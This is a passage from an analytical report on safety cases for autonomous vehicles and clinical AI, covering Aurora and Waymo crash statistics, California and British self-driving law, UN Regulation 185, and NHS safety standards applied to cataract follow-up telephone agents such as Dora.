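Crashes are more frequent than deaths, but Aurora still hasn't driven enough miles to show that its trucks crash no more often than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock used a human rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, or one every 526,000 miles. Aurora told shareholders that it had a perfect safety record over more than 250,000 driverless miles. If that means no crashes at all, the 3/n bound still allows a rate as high as one every 83,000 miles, about six times the human rate.

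Indicators provide more information from the same miles. If hard braking happens once every 10,000 miles, 440,000 miles would produce about 44 events, enough to notice if the rate had doubled. Simulation adds situations that would be rare or dangerous on the road, and FreightWaves' *Aurora unveils safety blueprint ahead of driverless truck debut* describes a virtual testing suite that runs millions of them. As with SMIRK, those results need an argument that simulated driving matches driving on the road.

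### What the crash comparisons show

Driverless taxis have covered far more miles than driverless trucks. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared 56.7 million driverless miles, covered up to January of that year, with human driving in the same cities. They found 85% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than they expected from human drivers, a statistically significant difference.

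The comparison has limits. The researchers work for the company, and because police records miss many crashes by human drivers, they had to estimate how many. At RAND's rate, human drivers would cause only about 0.6 deaths in that distance, so the study provides almost no evidence about deaths alone. It also covers cars on city streets, whereas a truck at highway speed needs much longer to stop and does more damage in a crash.

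Raw crash counts are harder to interpret. The California Assembly Transportation Committee's paper says companies reported 927 autonomous vehicle crashes to NHTSA in the previous twelve months. Since 2021 they had reported 218 crashes with injuries, seven of them serious, and two deaths. These figures don't give a crash rate without the number of miles driven over the same period. They also don't show who was at fault, and a study cited in the paper found that 58% of the crashes reported to California between 2018 and 2022 were rear-end collisions.

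### What American regulators ask for

Federal regulators do not approve a vehicle before it goes on sale. Under the rule summarised in the California Code of Regulations, the manufacturer certifies that the vehicle meets federal safety standards or obtains an exemption. Those standards deal mainly with equipment such as brakes and lights, not with how well software drives. NHTSA also requires companies to report crashes and publishes voluntary guidance, including the safety elements that Edge Case used. Aurora shared its safety case with federal agencies but did not need them to approve it before it started driving in Texas.

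California requires more. On 28 April 2026, its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted rules that allow heavy driverless trucks for the first time and make the safety case part of the permit process. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines a safety case in much the usual way. It must support the claim that the automated driving system creates no "unreasonable risk" of a crash, a death, or a new or worsened injury. The definition sets no numerical limit on that risk.

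A manufacturer must submit a "comprehensive description" of its safety case before testing vehicles, even with a safety driver, and again before deploying them. The description must summarise evidence in five areas: functional safety (the handling of faults), safety of the intended function, AI safety, cybersecurity and operational safety. The rules require a safety case, but the company only has to file this description, which can leave out the weak evidence that an assessor most needs to see. The department may ask for more information.

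California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the manufacturer to certify that it has tested its own vehicles and is satisfied that they are safe to deploy. Whoever completes each plan or report signs it under penalty of perjury to certify that the contents are correct. The signature does not record that a named person has accepted the residual risk. British law takes a different approach to naming who is responsible for a self-driving vehicle.

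The department must approve the application if the manufacturer has supplied everything required and has done enough testing to satisfy officials that the risk is not unreasonable. Officials may consult outside experts about the safety case, but they don't have to. The application fee is $3,275, which would not cover the cost of a review like Edge Case's.

Trucks also have to complete 500,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 500,000 without one. Up to 400,000 miles in each stage may come from other states. By the 3/n bound, the crash rate after half a million miles without a crash could still be as high as one every 167,000 miles. The requirement can stop a company that has barely tested its trucks, but the rest of the evidence that they are safe has to come from the safety case.

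After deployment, the department can now reduce the size of a fleet, restrict its hours or require a person in the vehicle. Previously, it could only do nothing or suspend or revoke the permit. It can also suspend a permit immediately if the manufacturer misrepresents safety information, which matters because the department relies heavily on what companies tell it. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian 20 feet after another driver had knocked the person into its path. The department revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused the video before the dragging.

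*California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026) reports that Aurora and its competitor Kodiak received the first permits to test driverless-capable trucks in California in August 2026, days after the Teamsters union sued to overturn the rules. If the rules survive, a company that deploys trucks will need approval for a new type of road, a new area, a new vehicle model, different hours or a speed increase of more than 15 miles per hour. It will also have to describe an updated safety case. A new software version is not on the list, so a company could retrain the network that drives the truck and keep the same permit.

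## Self-driving vehicles in Great Britain: a legal test and a named person who answers for it

Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further than California, where whoever completes a manufacturer's safety paperwork signs it under penalty of perjury. The Act sets a test that a vehicle must pass before it may drive itself, and makes a company responsible for how the vehicle drives. It also lets the government require that company to name an individual, who can go to prison if the company's safety information is false. Most of the Act is not yet in force, and the government cannot authorise any vehicle until Parliament approves a statement of what counts as safe driving.

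### The self-driving test

Under section 1, a vehicle passes the test if it has a feature intended to let it travel autonomously and can do so safely and legally. The Act defines "autonomously", "safely" and "legally".

- Autonomously: equipment controls the vehicle, and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention.
- Safely: the vehicle travels "to an acceptably safe standard".
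- Legally: it travels with "an acceptably low risk" of committing a traffic infraction.

SMIRK would fail the first definition because its safety depends on a driver watching the road. The other two definitions do not set the acceptance criterion, and section 2 requires ministers to supply part of it in a Statement of Safety Principles.

A vehicle passes the test only for particular locations and circumstances. The official notes to the Act, *Commentary on provisions of Act* (2024), give the example of a vehicle that can drive itself only on a motorway in daylight. An authorisation under sections 3 and 4 must state these operating conditions, how the user turns the feature on and off, and which of two modes it has. A "user-in-charge" feature drives for part of a journey, and someone in the vehicle must take over when prompted. A "no-user-in-charge" feature, such as one in an airport shuttle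 bus, can drive the whole way.

Section 47 protects the user-in-charge from prosecution for the way the vehicle drives itself. The protection normally ends if the vehicle asks the user to take over and the time allowed runs out. But section 7 requires rules to ensure, as far as reasonably practicable, that the vehicle deals safely with a user who does not respond, so a developer's safety argument cannot depend on the user being alert.

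### The two companies responsible

The user is no longer answerable for the driving. Section 6 therefore gives each authorised vehicle a duty holder, the "authorised self-driving entity", with general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass the test. According to an overview on Mondaq, this will probably be the manufacturer or the software developer in most cases. The company must be competent, of good repute and in good financial standing, and its name will appear on a public register.

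The word "continues" covers software updates, which California's permit rules do not list as changes needing approval. If an update makes a British vehicle unsafe, the vehicle no longer passes the test and the transport secretary can suspend or withdraw its authorisation under section 8. The transport secretary can also do so after a single traffic infraction, and can suspend an authorisation on suspicion alone while officials investigate. But these powers depend on the regulator getting good information about whether an update made the vehicle worse.

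Vehicles with no user in charge also need a licensed operator. Section 12 allows regulations that give the operator general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during a journey. Suppose a driverless taxi stops on a level crossing because a camera has failed. The self-driving entity would have to explain why it stopped there, and the operator would have to notice and get it moved. If these are separate companies, each safety case will rely on claims about the other company's work. Each company could then assume that the other has checked those claims, as happened at the Nimrod handover.

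Section 53 makes it an offence to run a vehicle with nobody able to take control unless an authorised feature is engaged and a licensed operator is overseeing the journey. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or life if the vehicle kills someone.

### False safety information and who goes to prison for it

Under sections 14 and 17, regulations can require a self-driving entity or operator to routinely collect safety information and share it with the government, and the transport secretary can demand particular information by notice. The main offences concern what the company then supplies or withholds. The table gives the maximum prison sentences for the most serious prosecutions, and a court can impose a fine as well or instead.

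| Section | Offence | Defence | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | A company fails to answer an information notice, or answers it falsely | It took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence | 2 years |
| 24(1) and (3) | A company gives false or misleading safety information, or fails to provide what the rules or a notice require | The same | 5 years |
| 24(4) | Anyone destroys, suppresses or alters required safety information to stop the government getting an accurate account | None in the section | 5 years |
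| 25 | Someone commits a section 24 offence that conceals a heightened risk, and an incident of that kind kills or seriously injures a person | The section 24 offence no longer had a significant effect on the risk when the incident happened | 14 years |

Section 24 also applies to companies that are still seeking authorisation, so it would cover a safety case submitted with an application. Prosecutors would not have to prove that the company knew a statement was false. Information is relevant to safety if it would affect a reasonable observer's assessment of how safely the vehicle is likely to travel. If a company reported SMIRK's average miss rate of 3.2% but left out the rate of about 8% for the construction worker, a court might find the average misleading even though it was accurate.

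The more serious offence, in section 25, requires a link between the missing information and the harm. If a company withholds tests showing that its vehicle often misses cyclists at dusk, and the vehicle then hits a cyclist at dusk, the offence could apply. It would not apply if the vehicle injured someone because its brakes failed. The company would have a defence if it had fixed the detection fault before the crash.

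Section 15 lets regulations require the company to nominate an individual, with that person's consent, to be responsible for its information. Under section 26, if the company commits an offence under section 20 or 24, the nominated individual commits it too. The individual has a defence if he or she proves that he or she took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence to prevent the company's offence. The court ignores the company's own due diligence defence when it decides whether the individual is liable, so it could in principle convict the individual after acquitting the company. Section 25 applies to any "person" who has committed the underlying offence, so the nominated individual also appears to face the 14-year maximum sentence.

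Senior managers are harder to convict than nominated individuals because, under section 27, a prosecutor has to show that the manager consented to or connived in the company's offence. A manager who never asked about the test results might avoid conviction, but a nominated individual would struggle to prove due diligence without having asked.

These rules would have given the people who signed the Nimrod safety case a strong reason to read it. But the nominated individual answers for the information and does not accept the residual risk. Suppose the company truthfully reports that its vehicle sometimes brakes late for motorcycles, and the transport secretary authorises it anyway. If someone later dies because of that weakness, the nominated individual has committed none of these offences. The transport secretary decided that the vehicle was acceptably safe, and the company had the duty to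 keep it so. Military aviation rules go further by making an Aviation Duty Holder personally accountable for the risk to life.

Section 15 also does not require the nominated individual to be senior. A company could choose a compliance officer with no power to delay a launch, unless the regulations prevent it. The threat of prison might encourage companies to send officials everything they have, which would protect the individual but make the important results harder to find.

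None of this can happen yet. The official text, updated to 12 June 2026, shows that no provision of Part 1 is in force, and that part contains the self-driving test, authorisation, operator licences and all the information offences. Section 53 is not in force either. The provisions already in force include offences of tampering with vehicle software, since January 2026, and most of the permit scheme for passenger services, since 15 May.

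### What "careful and competent" means

Section 2 requires the Statement of Safety Principles to aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that British roads are safer with these vehicles than without them. The government's draft statement, published in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (June 2026), sets the standard at the same level of safety as a careful and competent driver, although the Act allows a higher one.

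The department argues that a "careful and competent" driver is already better than average, since average drivers include people who are drunk, tired or distracted. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought this standard too low for machines that never get tired. The department replies that nobody has defined a higher standard, that the UN regulation uses the same one, and that asking for more would delay vehicles that could save lives. The first reply is weak, because nobody has clearly defined "careful and competent" either. Respondents mostly listed things that good drivers do.

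The department turned those descriptions into ten principles. A self-driving vehicle should:

1. follow traffic laws and the Highway Code
2. keep control at all times
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards
4. adapt to road and weather conditions
5. behave predictably
6. improve road safety for everyone, without a disproportionate increase in risk to any group
7. interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk
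8. interact safely with the emergency services
9. drive itself only within its design limits
10. take account of the territory where it operates.

The department considered a numerical standard, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, and decided against it. British pilot schemes will be too small to produce statistically significant results in the short to medium term. Crash rates also vary between types of road, some police forces have had trouble recording collisions, and the collision results would come after the decision to authorise.

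The objection about scale is strong for deaths but weaker for ordinary crashes. If careful drivers have one reported crash every million miles, the 3/n bound requires three million crash-free miles, which 100 cars could drive in a year at 30,000 miles each. The cars would have to be much safer than those drivers to have a good chance of avoiding a reported crash over that distance, but a numerical target might be workable for a large fleet after a few years. With or without a target, section 38 will require the government to report on the fleet's safety every year.

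Without a numerical safety standard, the argument depends on the department's view that vehicles which behave like careful and competent drivers will be as safe as those drivers. An examiner can judge a person from a short drive because people who handle one roundabout well usually handle the next. A learned system may handle two roundabouts and then fail at a third because of an unusual shadow. The department accepts that automated vehicles may bring different risks from human drivers.

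Principle 10 also limits the evidence from abroad that an applicant can use. The consultation cites Waymo's American results, including a study of 25.3 million miles that found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers. But a comparison with ordinary American drivers would not meet principle 10, which calls for comparisons with unimpaired, undistracted British drivers who obey the rules, on comparable roads.

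### Evidence for one principle

An applicant might support principle 4, on road and weather conditions, with the claim that its vehicle can always stop within the distance it can see to be clear. Suppose the vehicle takes half a second to react and slows at 7 metres per second squared on a dry road, but only 4 on a wet one. With v for speed and a for deceleration, the stopping distance is:

0.5v + v² / 2a

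At 30 mph (13.4 metres per second), the calculated stopping distance is about 20 metres on a dry road and 29 metres on a wet one. If parked vans limit the clear view to 20 metres, the vehicle has to slow to about 24 mph on a wet road.

The applicant could simulate thousands of combinations of speed, grip and visibility, then measure real stopping distances on a wet track to check the simulator. It could use logs from supervised driving to check whether the vehicle slowed down on British streets. If the vehicle was never too fast in 600 independent and representative wet-road approaches, the 3/n bound would put its failure rate at no more than 0.5%. The applicant could also compare the vehicle's speeds with those of careful local drivers in the same places.

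One defeater is that the vehicle may not be able to detect how slippery the road is until it brakes. Another is that rain on a real camera lens may hide more than simulated rain does. If the company has no evidence from snow or ice, it should ask for an authorisation that excludes them, and principle 9 would then require the vehicle to detect when it is reaching that limit.

### How industry and lawyers responded

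The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* supports the narrow scope, the careful and competent standard, and the use of behaviours instead of numbers. The trade association also wants more guidance on applying the principles, flexibility to judge behaviour in context, and continued alignment with international rules. Flexibility would make sense when, for example, a vehicle has to cross a solid white line to give a cyclist room, but it would also make it harder for an assessor to say that a vehicle has failed.

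The law firm Stewarts asked for stricter wording. Clinch and Chamberlayne explain that the firm wants vehicles to take active steps to minimise risk, whereas principle 6 says only that they should "seek to" minimise it. The firm also thinks being "considerate around" vulnerable road users is a weaker duty than the careful and competent standard implies, and it wants the principles to cover riders of small electric vehicles. Requiring active steps would help an assessor only if the applicant also had to show which steps it had taken and how well they worked.

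Stewarts criticised the draft for not dealing expressly with cyber resilience, data collection or monitoring. The department says these belong in other parts of the framework. techUK suggested publishing a map of where the framework addresses each public concern, which would show whether it leaves any out.

According to techUK, by autumn 2026 the department was analysing the responses and expected to consult on the rest of the framework around the start of 2027. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the final statement before the transport secretary can authorise any vehicle.

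### Passenger pilots under the permit scheme

Companies can run passenger services before full authorisation begins. The overview on Mondaq lists Waymo, Wayve and Baidu among the companies bringing trials to London in 2026. A permit under section 82 exempts a service from taxi, private hire and bus law, and specifies the areas, vehicles and period it covers. Before granting a permit, the national authority must consult the traffic authorities and emergency services likely to be substantially affected. A taxi-like service also needs the consent of local licensing authorities, which have six weeks to refuse and must give written reasons if they do.

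The Act's permit provisions do not require a safety case or require the vehicle to pass the self-driving test. The authority could ask for a safety case through regulations on the content of applications, or make one a condition of the permit. The permit holder must publish reports on how it safeguards passengers and meets the needs of older and disabled people, but these reports need not include an argument that the vehicle drives safely.

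Officials examine the driving when they consider applications for a separate permission, called a vehicle special order. For this, the Vehicle Certification Agency and the agency that runs Britain's driving tests have adapted the driving examiners' assessment framework to automated vehicles. The department expects the framework to help with full authorisation later, so the pilots will also test the assessment method.

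The information offences are not in force, and they would not cover a company that held only a permit, because they apply to self-driving entities, licensed operators and applicants for those roles. Other laws, such as those on fraud, may apply, but a pilot service can carry passengers without a nominated individual. The permit conditions therefore matter more, since they can require the company to share its safety data.

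### The UN regulation and its safety case

The Act's authorisation provisions do not mention a safety case. That requirement comes from type approval, the earlier stage at which an authority checks a vehicle design against technical rules. A UN vehicle-standards forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The regulation, number 185 in the UN series, covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The British government expected it to come into force in early 2027, so in December 2026 manufacturers still cannot get approval under it.

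The forum also adopted a parallel global technical regulation. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that countries must implement it through their own rules, so it could work alongside self-certification in the United States.

Regulation 185 requires a safety case showing that the driving system is free from unreasonable risk. As a general concept, the system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer also needs a safety management system, meaning its procedures for finding and controlling risks from design to the end of the vehicle's life. The management system covers the company rather than the vehicle, much like the "Trustworthy" branch of Aurora's case. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, said that the rules rely more on the safety case, the management system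 and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests.

UN News (2026) reports that the management system must be audited and that test environments, including simulators, must meet strict credibility criteria. An approval authority could check all of these by following one claim, such as the one about stopping in the rain. An auditor might compare the simulator's stopping distances with measurements from a wet track. If the stopping distance is 25 metres in the simulator and 29 on the track, every simulated drive in the rain becomes doubtful. The auditor could then ask who noticed the difference, who decided how to respond, and whether a near miss in the rain next winter would prompt anyone to reopen the claim. Repeating a few track tests would show whether the manufacturer's measurements were right.

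This checks the document against the vehicle, but the result depends on the auditor's skill, and two authorities could reach different verdicts on the same case. Countries that apply UN vehicle regulations generally accept each other's approvals, so a manufacturer might seek approval from the most lenient authority.

Guidance could reduce these differences. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes a draft that explains the requirements and the evidence for them to manufacturers, authorities and inspection bodies. The details are still under discussion, and a UN working group is due to consider the safety-case provisions in The Hague on 7–11 December 2026.

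## Clinical AI in the NHS: a safety case signed by a clinician

Health software in England is supposed to have two safety cases before anyone uses it to care for patients. The maker writes one under the DCB0129 standard, and each organisation that deploys the software, such as a hospital, writes its own under DCB0160. A clinical safety officer must approve each case. The officer must be a registered clinician, such as a doctor or nurse, with training in managing risk, whereas Britain's self-driving law does not specify what expertise its nominated individual must have.

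### Two safety cases for one product

According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, the standards first appeared in 2009 and the current versions date from 2018. Under these standards, both makers and users keep a hazard log, which lists each way the software could harm a patient, with its causes, its controls and a risk rating. The rating comes from a matrix of the harm's severity and likelihood. A clinical safety case report then summarises the argument and evidence that the product is safe.

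Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues explain in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* that the maker can reuse its case for every customer, but each customer has to assess its own use. This is a modular case like the one between the AI developer and the wholesaler. If a maker has tested a telephone agent only on fluent English speakers, a hospital where many patients speak little English has a hazard that the maker's evidence doesn't cover. The hospital has to address that hazard in its own case.

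Senior management appoints the safety officer, provides the staff and decides whether to release or deploy the product. The officer's approval means a clinician has judged the clinical risks and controls, but it is not an independent assessment, because the officer normally works for the organisation whose product or project is under review. Management must still accept the residual risk.

Oskrochi and colleagues report that no central body monitors compliance. Suppliers under one of the health service's assurance schemes are an exception. According to NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, its Clinical Safety Group must review and sign off the maker's risk management plan, safety case report and hazard log before it issues a "Clinical Authority to Release".

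### A hazard log for a telephone agent

Aftab's University of York thesis, *Safety Assurance for Patient-Facing Clinical Conversational Agents (CAs)* (2025), works through a safety case for an agent that several NHS trusts already use. The agent, given the pseudonym Hinata in the thesis, telephones patients after cataract surgery, asks about redness, severe pain, disturbed vision, new floaters and flashing lights, and decides whether to refer them back to the hospital. One piece of software turns speech into text, a learned component interprets what the patient said, and a dialogue manager chooses what to say next.

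The analysis covers what would happen if each piece of information passing through the system were missing, unwanted, early, late or wrong. For example, the learned component might record "no floaters" when the patient has reported them. Hinata would then recommend no referral, and a detached retina could go untreated until the patient lost sight. Workshops with the developers and clinicians produced a log of four hazards.

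| Hazard | Likelihood | Severity | Main causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinata fails to refer a patient who needs review | Low | Major | Misunderstood or missing answers; a supervisor's wrong entry |
| Hinata refers a patient unnecessarily | Low | Minor | The same |
| The referral comes late | Low | Major | A supervisor's delay |
| Hinata talks to the wrong person | Low | Major | A missing or wrong answer |

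In the thesis's risk matrix, a low likelihood of major harm is "undesirable" and acceptable only if reducing the risk further is impractical. A low likelihood of minor harm needs no further action. The controls include reading a summary back to the patient, a fallback for when the learned component has low confidence, and human review.

Workshop participants rated a missed referral as unlikely because of these controls, so the rating depends on how well those controls work. The thesis describes the human review as mandatory, but in practice two reviewers check a call only when the agent is uncertain or the call falls into a routine sample, so only the sample can catch a call in which the agent confidently misunderstands a patient.

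Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 patients report a serious symptom and the learned component misses 10% of them, the most that its requirements allow. If half of the 100 affected patients correct the mistake when they hear the summary, 50 remain. A random check of one call in ten would find about 5 of those, leaving 45 patients without a referral. The matrix in the thesis gives no frequency for "low", so a safety officer could not use it to decide whether 45 is too many.

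Aftab sets 90% thresholds for the learned component's overall accuracy, recognition of critical symptoms, and detection of unfamiliar utterances. Stakeholders agreed these figures using internal statistics. Like SMIRK's 93%, the thresholds were not derived from a tolerable number of missed patients.

The GSN diagram also turns a requirement for 90% accuracy in detecting unfamiliar utterances into a claim about 90% confidence. A careful safety officer would send this claim back, because a model can report 90% confidence and be wrong far more than 10% of the time, as the thesis shows with another model.

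In the same thesis, Aftab is more open about an unsolved problem in the safety case for a prototype that calculates insulin doses in pregnancy. If a woman who weighs 70 kilograms gives her weight as 154, meaning pounds, and the agent assumes kilograms, the dose could be more than twice what it should be. The agent states the units and asks the user to confirm the figure. But the prototype had no reliable way to detect its own uncertainty, so Aftab marks the claim that it can do so as undeveloped.

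Three people connected with the product or its clinical pathway, one technical and two clinical, gave their opinions of the Hinata case in two interviews lasting about 70 minutes in total. They found the hazards realistic. A medical director called the safety case a "governance wrapper" and stressed that the board has to be sure it has reduced the risks as far as it can. The interviews are some evidence that the case helps managers and engineers talk to each other, but they don't show that an independent reviewer would accept the argument.

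### What the Dora study measured

More clinical evidence is public for Dora, a telephone agent from the Oxford company Ufonia that also follows up cataract patients. Aftab does not identify the product behind Hinata, so the hazard log above cannot be assumed to be Dora's. *Ethics in conversation*, by Kaas, Porter and other researchers from York and Ufonia, presents an ethics assurance case for voice agents in healthcare.

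*Accuracy and safety of an autonomous artificial intelligence clinical assistant* (Meinert, Milne-Ives and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of the first version of Dora at hospitals in London and Oxford. Dora called patients about three to four weeks after routine surgery. An ophthalmologist listened to each call, could take over if necessary, and decided independently whether the patient needed further review. The analysis included 202 patients, and Dora completed 195 of the calls without help.

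| | Ophthalmologist: discharge | Ophthalmologist: review |
|---|---|---|
| Dora: discharge | 113 | 4 |
| Dora: review | 18 | 60 |

Dora identified 60 of the 64 patients who needed review, a sensitivity of 94%, and cleared 113 of the other 131, a specificity of 86%. When a clinician called back the four patients whom only Dora had cleared, none needed further review. The disagreements came mainly from transcription errors and misunderstood answers, such as "no, yes".

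The results for individual symptoms are less certain. Meinert and colleagues report 100% sensitivity for redness, but the confidence interval starts at 16%, which implies that only two patients had the symptom. Sensitivity for vision problems was 67%. They think the yes-or-no question made it hard for patients to describe subtle changes, and say Ufonia has since updated this feature.

Nobody in the study had a detached retina or endophthalmitis, a serious infection inside the eye. The 94% figure is therefore very little evidence about the complications that matter most. If a complication affected one patient in 1,000, a study would need about 60,000 patients to include 60 cases. Even if Dora caught all 60, its true miss rate could still be as high as 5% under the 3/n bound.

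The comparison also depended on one ophthalmologist's opinion of each patient. Two ophthalmologists supervised all the calls, and both list Ufonia among their affiliations. They could not see Dora's decisions, which reduces the risk of bias, but clinicians with no connection to the company would have given stronger evidence.

### The argument for discharge without a clinician

Meinert and colleagues expected hospitals to discharge patients without further assessment by a clinician if Dora cleared them. The argument is that an ophthalmologist who hears the same answers nearly always reaches the same decision as Dora, that no harm came from the few cases where Dora cleared a patient the ophthalmologist would not have, and that clinicians can spend the time they save on patients with problems. Dora cleared 60% of the patients whose calls it completed. The estimated staff cost fell from £46.96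 to £11.78 per patient, not counting the price of Dora.

This argument compares Dora with a doctor on the telephone, but in London Dora would replace an appointment at which someone examines the eye. All 37 London patients whom Dora cleared had a planned review anyway, and staff unexpectedly changed the treatment of 7 of them. The supervising ophthalmologist had also cleared all 7 by telephone, so the agreement between the two cannot show what a telephone call misses. Most of the treatment changes across the study followed mild findings without symptoms, which doctors often leave untreated.

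Oxford was different because its patients had no routine hospital follow-up. The hospital discharged them on the day of surgery and advised them to see an optometrist after six weeks. A call from Dora gave these patients an extra check, so with the same error rate, Dora could improve care in Oxford and worsen it in London. This is a good reason for each hospital to write its own safety case.

The four harmless disagreements are also weak evidence about a large service. At the same rate, 10,000 completed calls would produce about 205 patients whom Dora cleared but an ophthalmologist would have reviewed. Four harmless cases out of four are consistent, at the usual 95% level, with up to 53% of such patients needing treatment, or about 108 of the 205. The true number may be close to zero, but a hospital would need many more cases to establish that.

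*Multilingual Voice AI for Postoperative Cataract Follow-Up in Turkish Speaking Patients* (Sevgi, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a process from which NHS hospitals have not fully removed the clinician. A rule-based system governs Dora's questions, a fixed algorithm produces a "Pass" or "Fail", and a clinician reviews the report. A clinician who reads only that report cannot discover a misheard answer, and is in the same position as an employee who approves payments from the agent's summary. Listening to every recording would catch more errors but would take up much of the time Dora is meant to save.

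Other research supports caution. *Optimizing the Postcataract Patient Journey Using AI-Driven Teleconsultation* reports that a Dutch version of Dora classed 41% of patients as having no clinical concerns one week after surgery, so most would still have needed a callback. *Artificial Intelligence in Cataract Care*, a review of the field, concludes that the British results justify further clinical evaluation but do not show that Dora can replace conventional visits everywhere.

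### When a language model does the talking

Ufonia and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London are preparing a trial of Dora in ten languages. York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy is a partner, according to the University of York (2025). A large language model will hold the conversation and answer patients' questions, but the fixed algorithm will still make the triage recommendation and clinicians will still oversee the results.

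Keeping the algorithm means an engineer can still trace and test one part of the system completely. But the algorithm cannot correct a bad input. If the model summarises "I see flashes when I turn my head" as tiredness, the algorithm will correctly apply the rule for tiredness and miss the real symptom. Open conversation also adds hazards that a fixed list of questions mostly avoids. The model might tell a worried patient that flashing lights are normal, and the patient might then decide not to mention them.

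Seven Turkish speakers discussed a recorded call with Sevgi and colleagues. They wanted notice before the call, a way to verify the caller, a slower pace, tolerance of regional dialects and access to a clinician for complicated problems. These are also safety controls, because a patient who suspects fraud may hang up and a model that misunderstands a dialect may record the wrong symptom. The group was too small to show how common these problems are, but it identified hazards for the developers to test for before the trial.

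AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note, are a more common use of language models. In its April 2025 guidance on ambient scribing, NHS England asks for the maker's DCB0129 safety case, the user's DCB0160 safety case, a data protection assessment and monitoring after deployment. It says that a product that only transcribes speech is probably not a medical device, but one that uses generative AI to summarise probably is. Clinicians have to check the draft before they rely on it.

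That check needs testing too. A draft might record that a patient still takes a blood thinner when she said she had stopped. If 2% of drafts contain a serious error and a doctor writes 6,600 notes a year, 132 drafts will contain one. A doctor who catches 80% of them will still approve about 26. A hospital could measure how many its doctors catch by having them review simulated drafts with planted errors, as in the payment case, preferably at the end of a busy clinic.

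### How many tools have a completed case

Most digital tools in the NHS appear to have no documented safety case. In early 2025, Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in England. The replies listed 14,747 deployments, and 147 organisations gave enough detail to assess compliance for 9,292 of them. Among the deployments with assurance data, about 17% had safety case reports under both standards, 13% under one, and 70% under neither. Thirteen organisations said every tool they used was fully assured.

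These figures cover all kinds of digital tools, so they don't show how AI products compare. Organisations may also have counted differently, because the original standards cover some clerical software while later guidance concentrates on direct care. Three trusts reported three tools each, and another organisation reported 1,115. The paper's estimate that more than 10,000 tools lack documented assurance seems to apply the 70% figure to every deployment, including those with no compliance data.

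The count also doesn't assess whether the argument in each report is sound. Staff may have assessed some of the undocumented tools without keeping a proper record. But if the record is missing, a safety officer cannot review the case, and nobody will know which assumptions to recheck when the tool changes.

Safety officers have little time for this work. A follow-up analysis, described in BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation* (2026), found an average of 1.3 full-time safety officers per trust. Trusts reported an average of 107 tools. At 220 working days a year, officers have less than three days per tool for new assessments, updates and incidents combined. The real figure is probably lower, since many officers do the job alongside other duties.

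### What the review has changed

NHS England began reviewing the standards in December 2024, and Digital Health's *NHS England launches digital clinical safety standards review* (2024) lists AI among the reasons. Eleven focus groups met in the first half of 2025. They wanted to keep mandatory standards, with stricter requirements for riskier products and clearer consequences for organisations that ignore the rules. They identified AI governance and monitoring after deployment as gaps.

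The public consultation ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. The 2018 versions of both standards still applied when it closed. NHS England plans to publish a report on the responses and then revise the standards, though it may issue new guidance or templates sooner.

Parliament has already changed the law so that a revised standard could require compliance and bind IT suppliers directly, under amendments that came into force in July 2025 and February 2026. NHS England says that health and care bodies currently only have to "have regard to" the standards, although NHS Digital's *Clinical risk management standards* describes compliance as mandatory. This means a body can usually depart from a standard if it has considered it and has a good reason. The new powers will benefit patients only if someone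 checks the safety cases and acts when they are missing.

### Medical-device law and changes approved in advance

Some health software must also meet medical-device law, which focuses on the product and its intended use. Dora is a class I device, the lowest-risk class in Britain. Makers of most class I devices declare compliance themselves and register the product with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), so no outside body examines it before sale. An independent approved body must assess devices in higher classes. A hospital that sees a device mark on a telephone agent must therefore check the class before assuming that anyone outside the company has checked the evidence.

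The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has asked for a full assurance case for one type of device, the infusion pump, which delivers drugs and fluids into the body. The agency received about 56,000 reports of problems with these pumps between 2005 and 2009. Its draft guidance in 2010 and final guidance in 2014 asked makers to include a safety assurance case when they applied to sell a pump. For example, a maker might claim that its pump cannot deliver a dangerous overdose if a key sticks, and would then have to connect that claim to the design, the alarms and the test results. An official outside the company would read the argument before the pump went on sale, a step the NHS standards do not generally require.

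The FDA's main innovation for AI devices is the predetermined change control plan, which lets a maker get approval for specified future changes when it first applies to sell the device. Congress gave the agency explicit authority for these plans in 2022, and the FDA finalised its guidance for AI software in December 2024. The plan describes each change, sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain, test and release the new version, and assesses the benefits and risks. A maker that follows the plan does not need a new application for those changes.

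The maker of a fictional telephone agent might want to retrain it every three months to understand more accents. The plan could restrict each new version to the same patients and the same five symptoms, and require it to miss no more than 2 of 63 serious symptoms in recorded calls not used in training. Meeting that limit would show with 95% confidence that the miss rate was below 10%, by the same reasoning as the 3/n bound. As with SMIRK's pedestrians, the limit would protect small groups better if the maker applied it to each accent separately.

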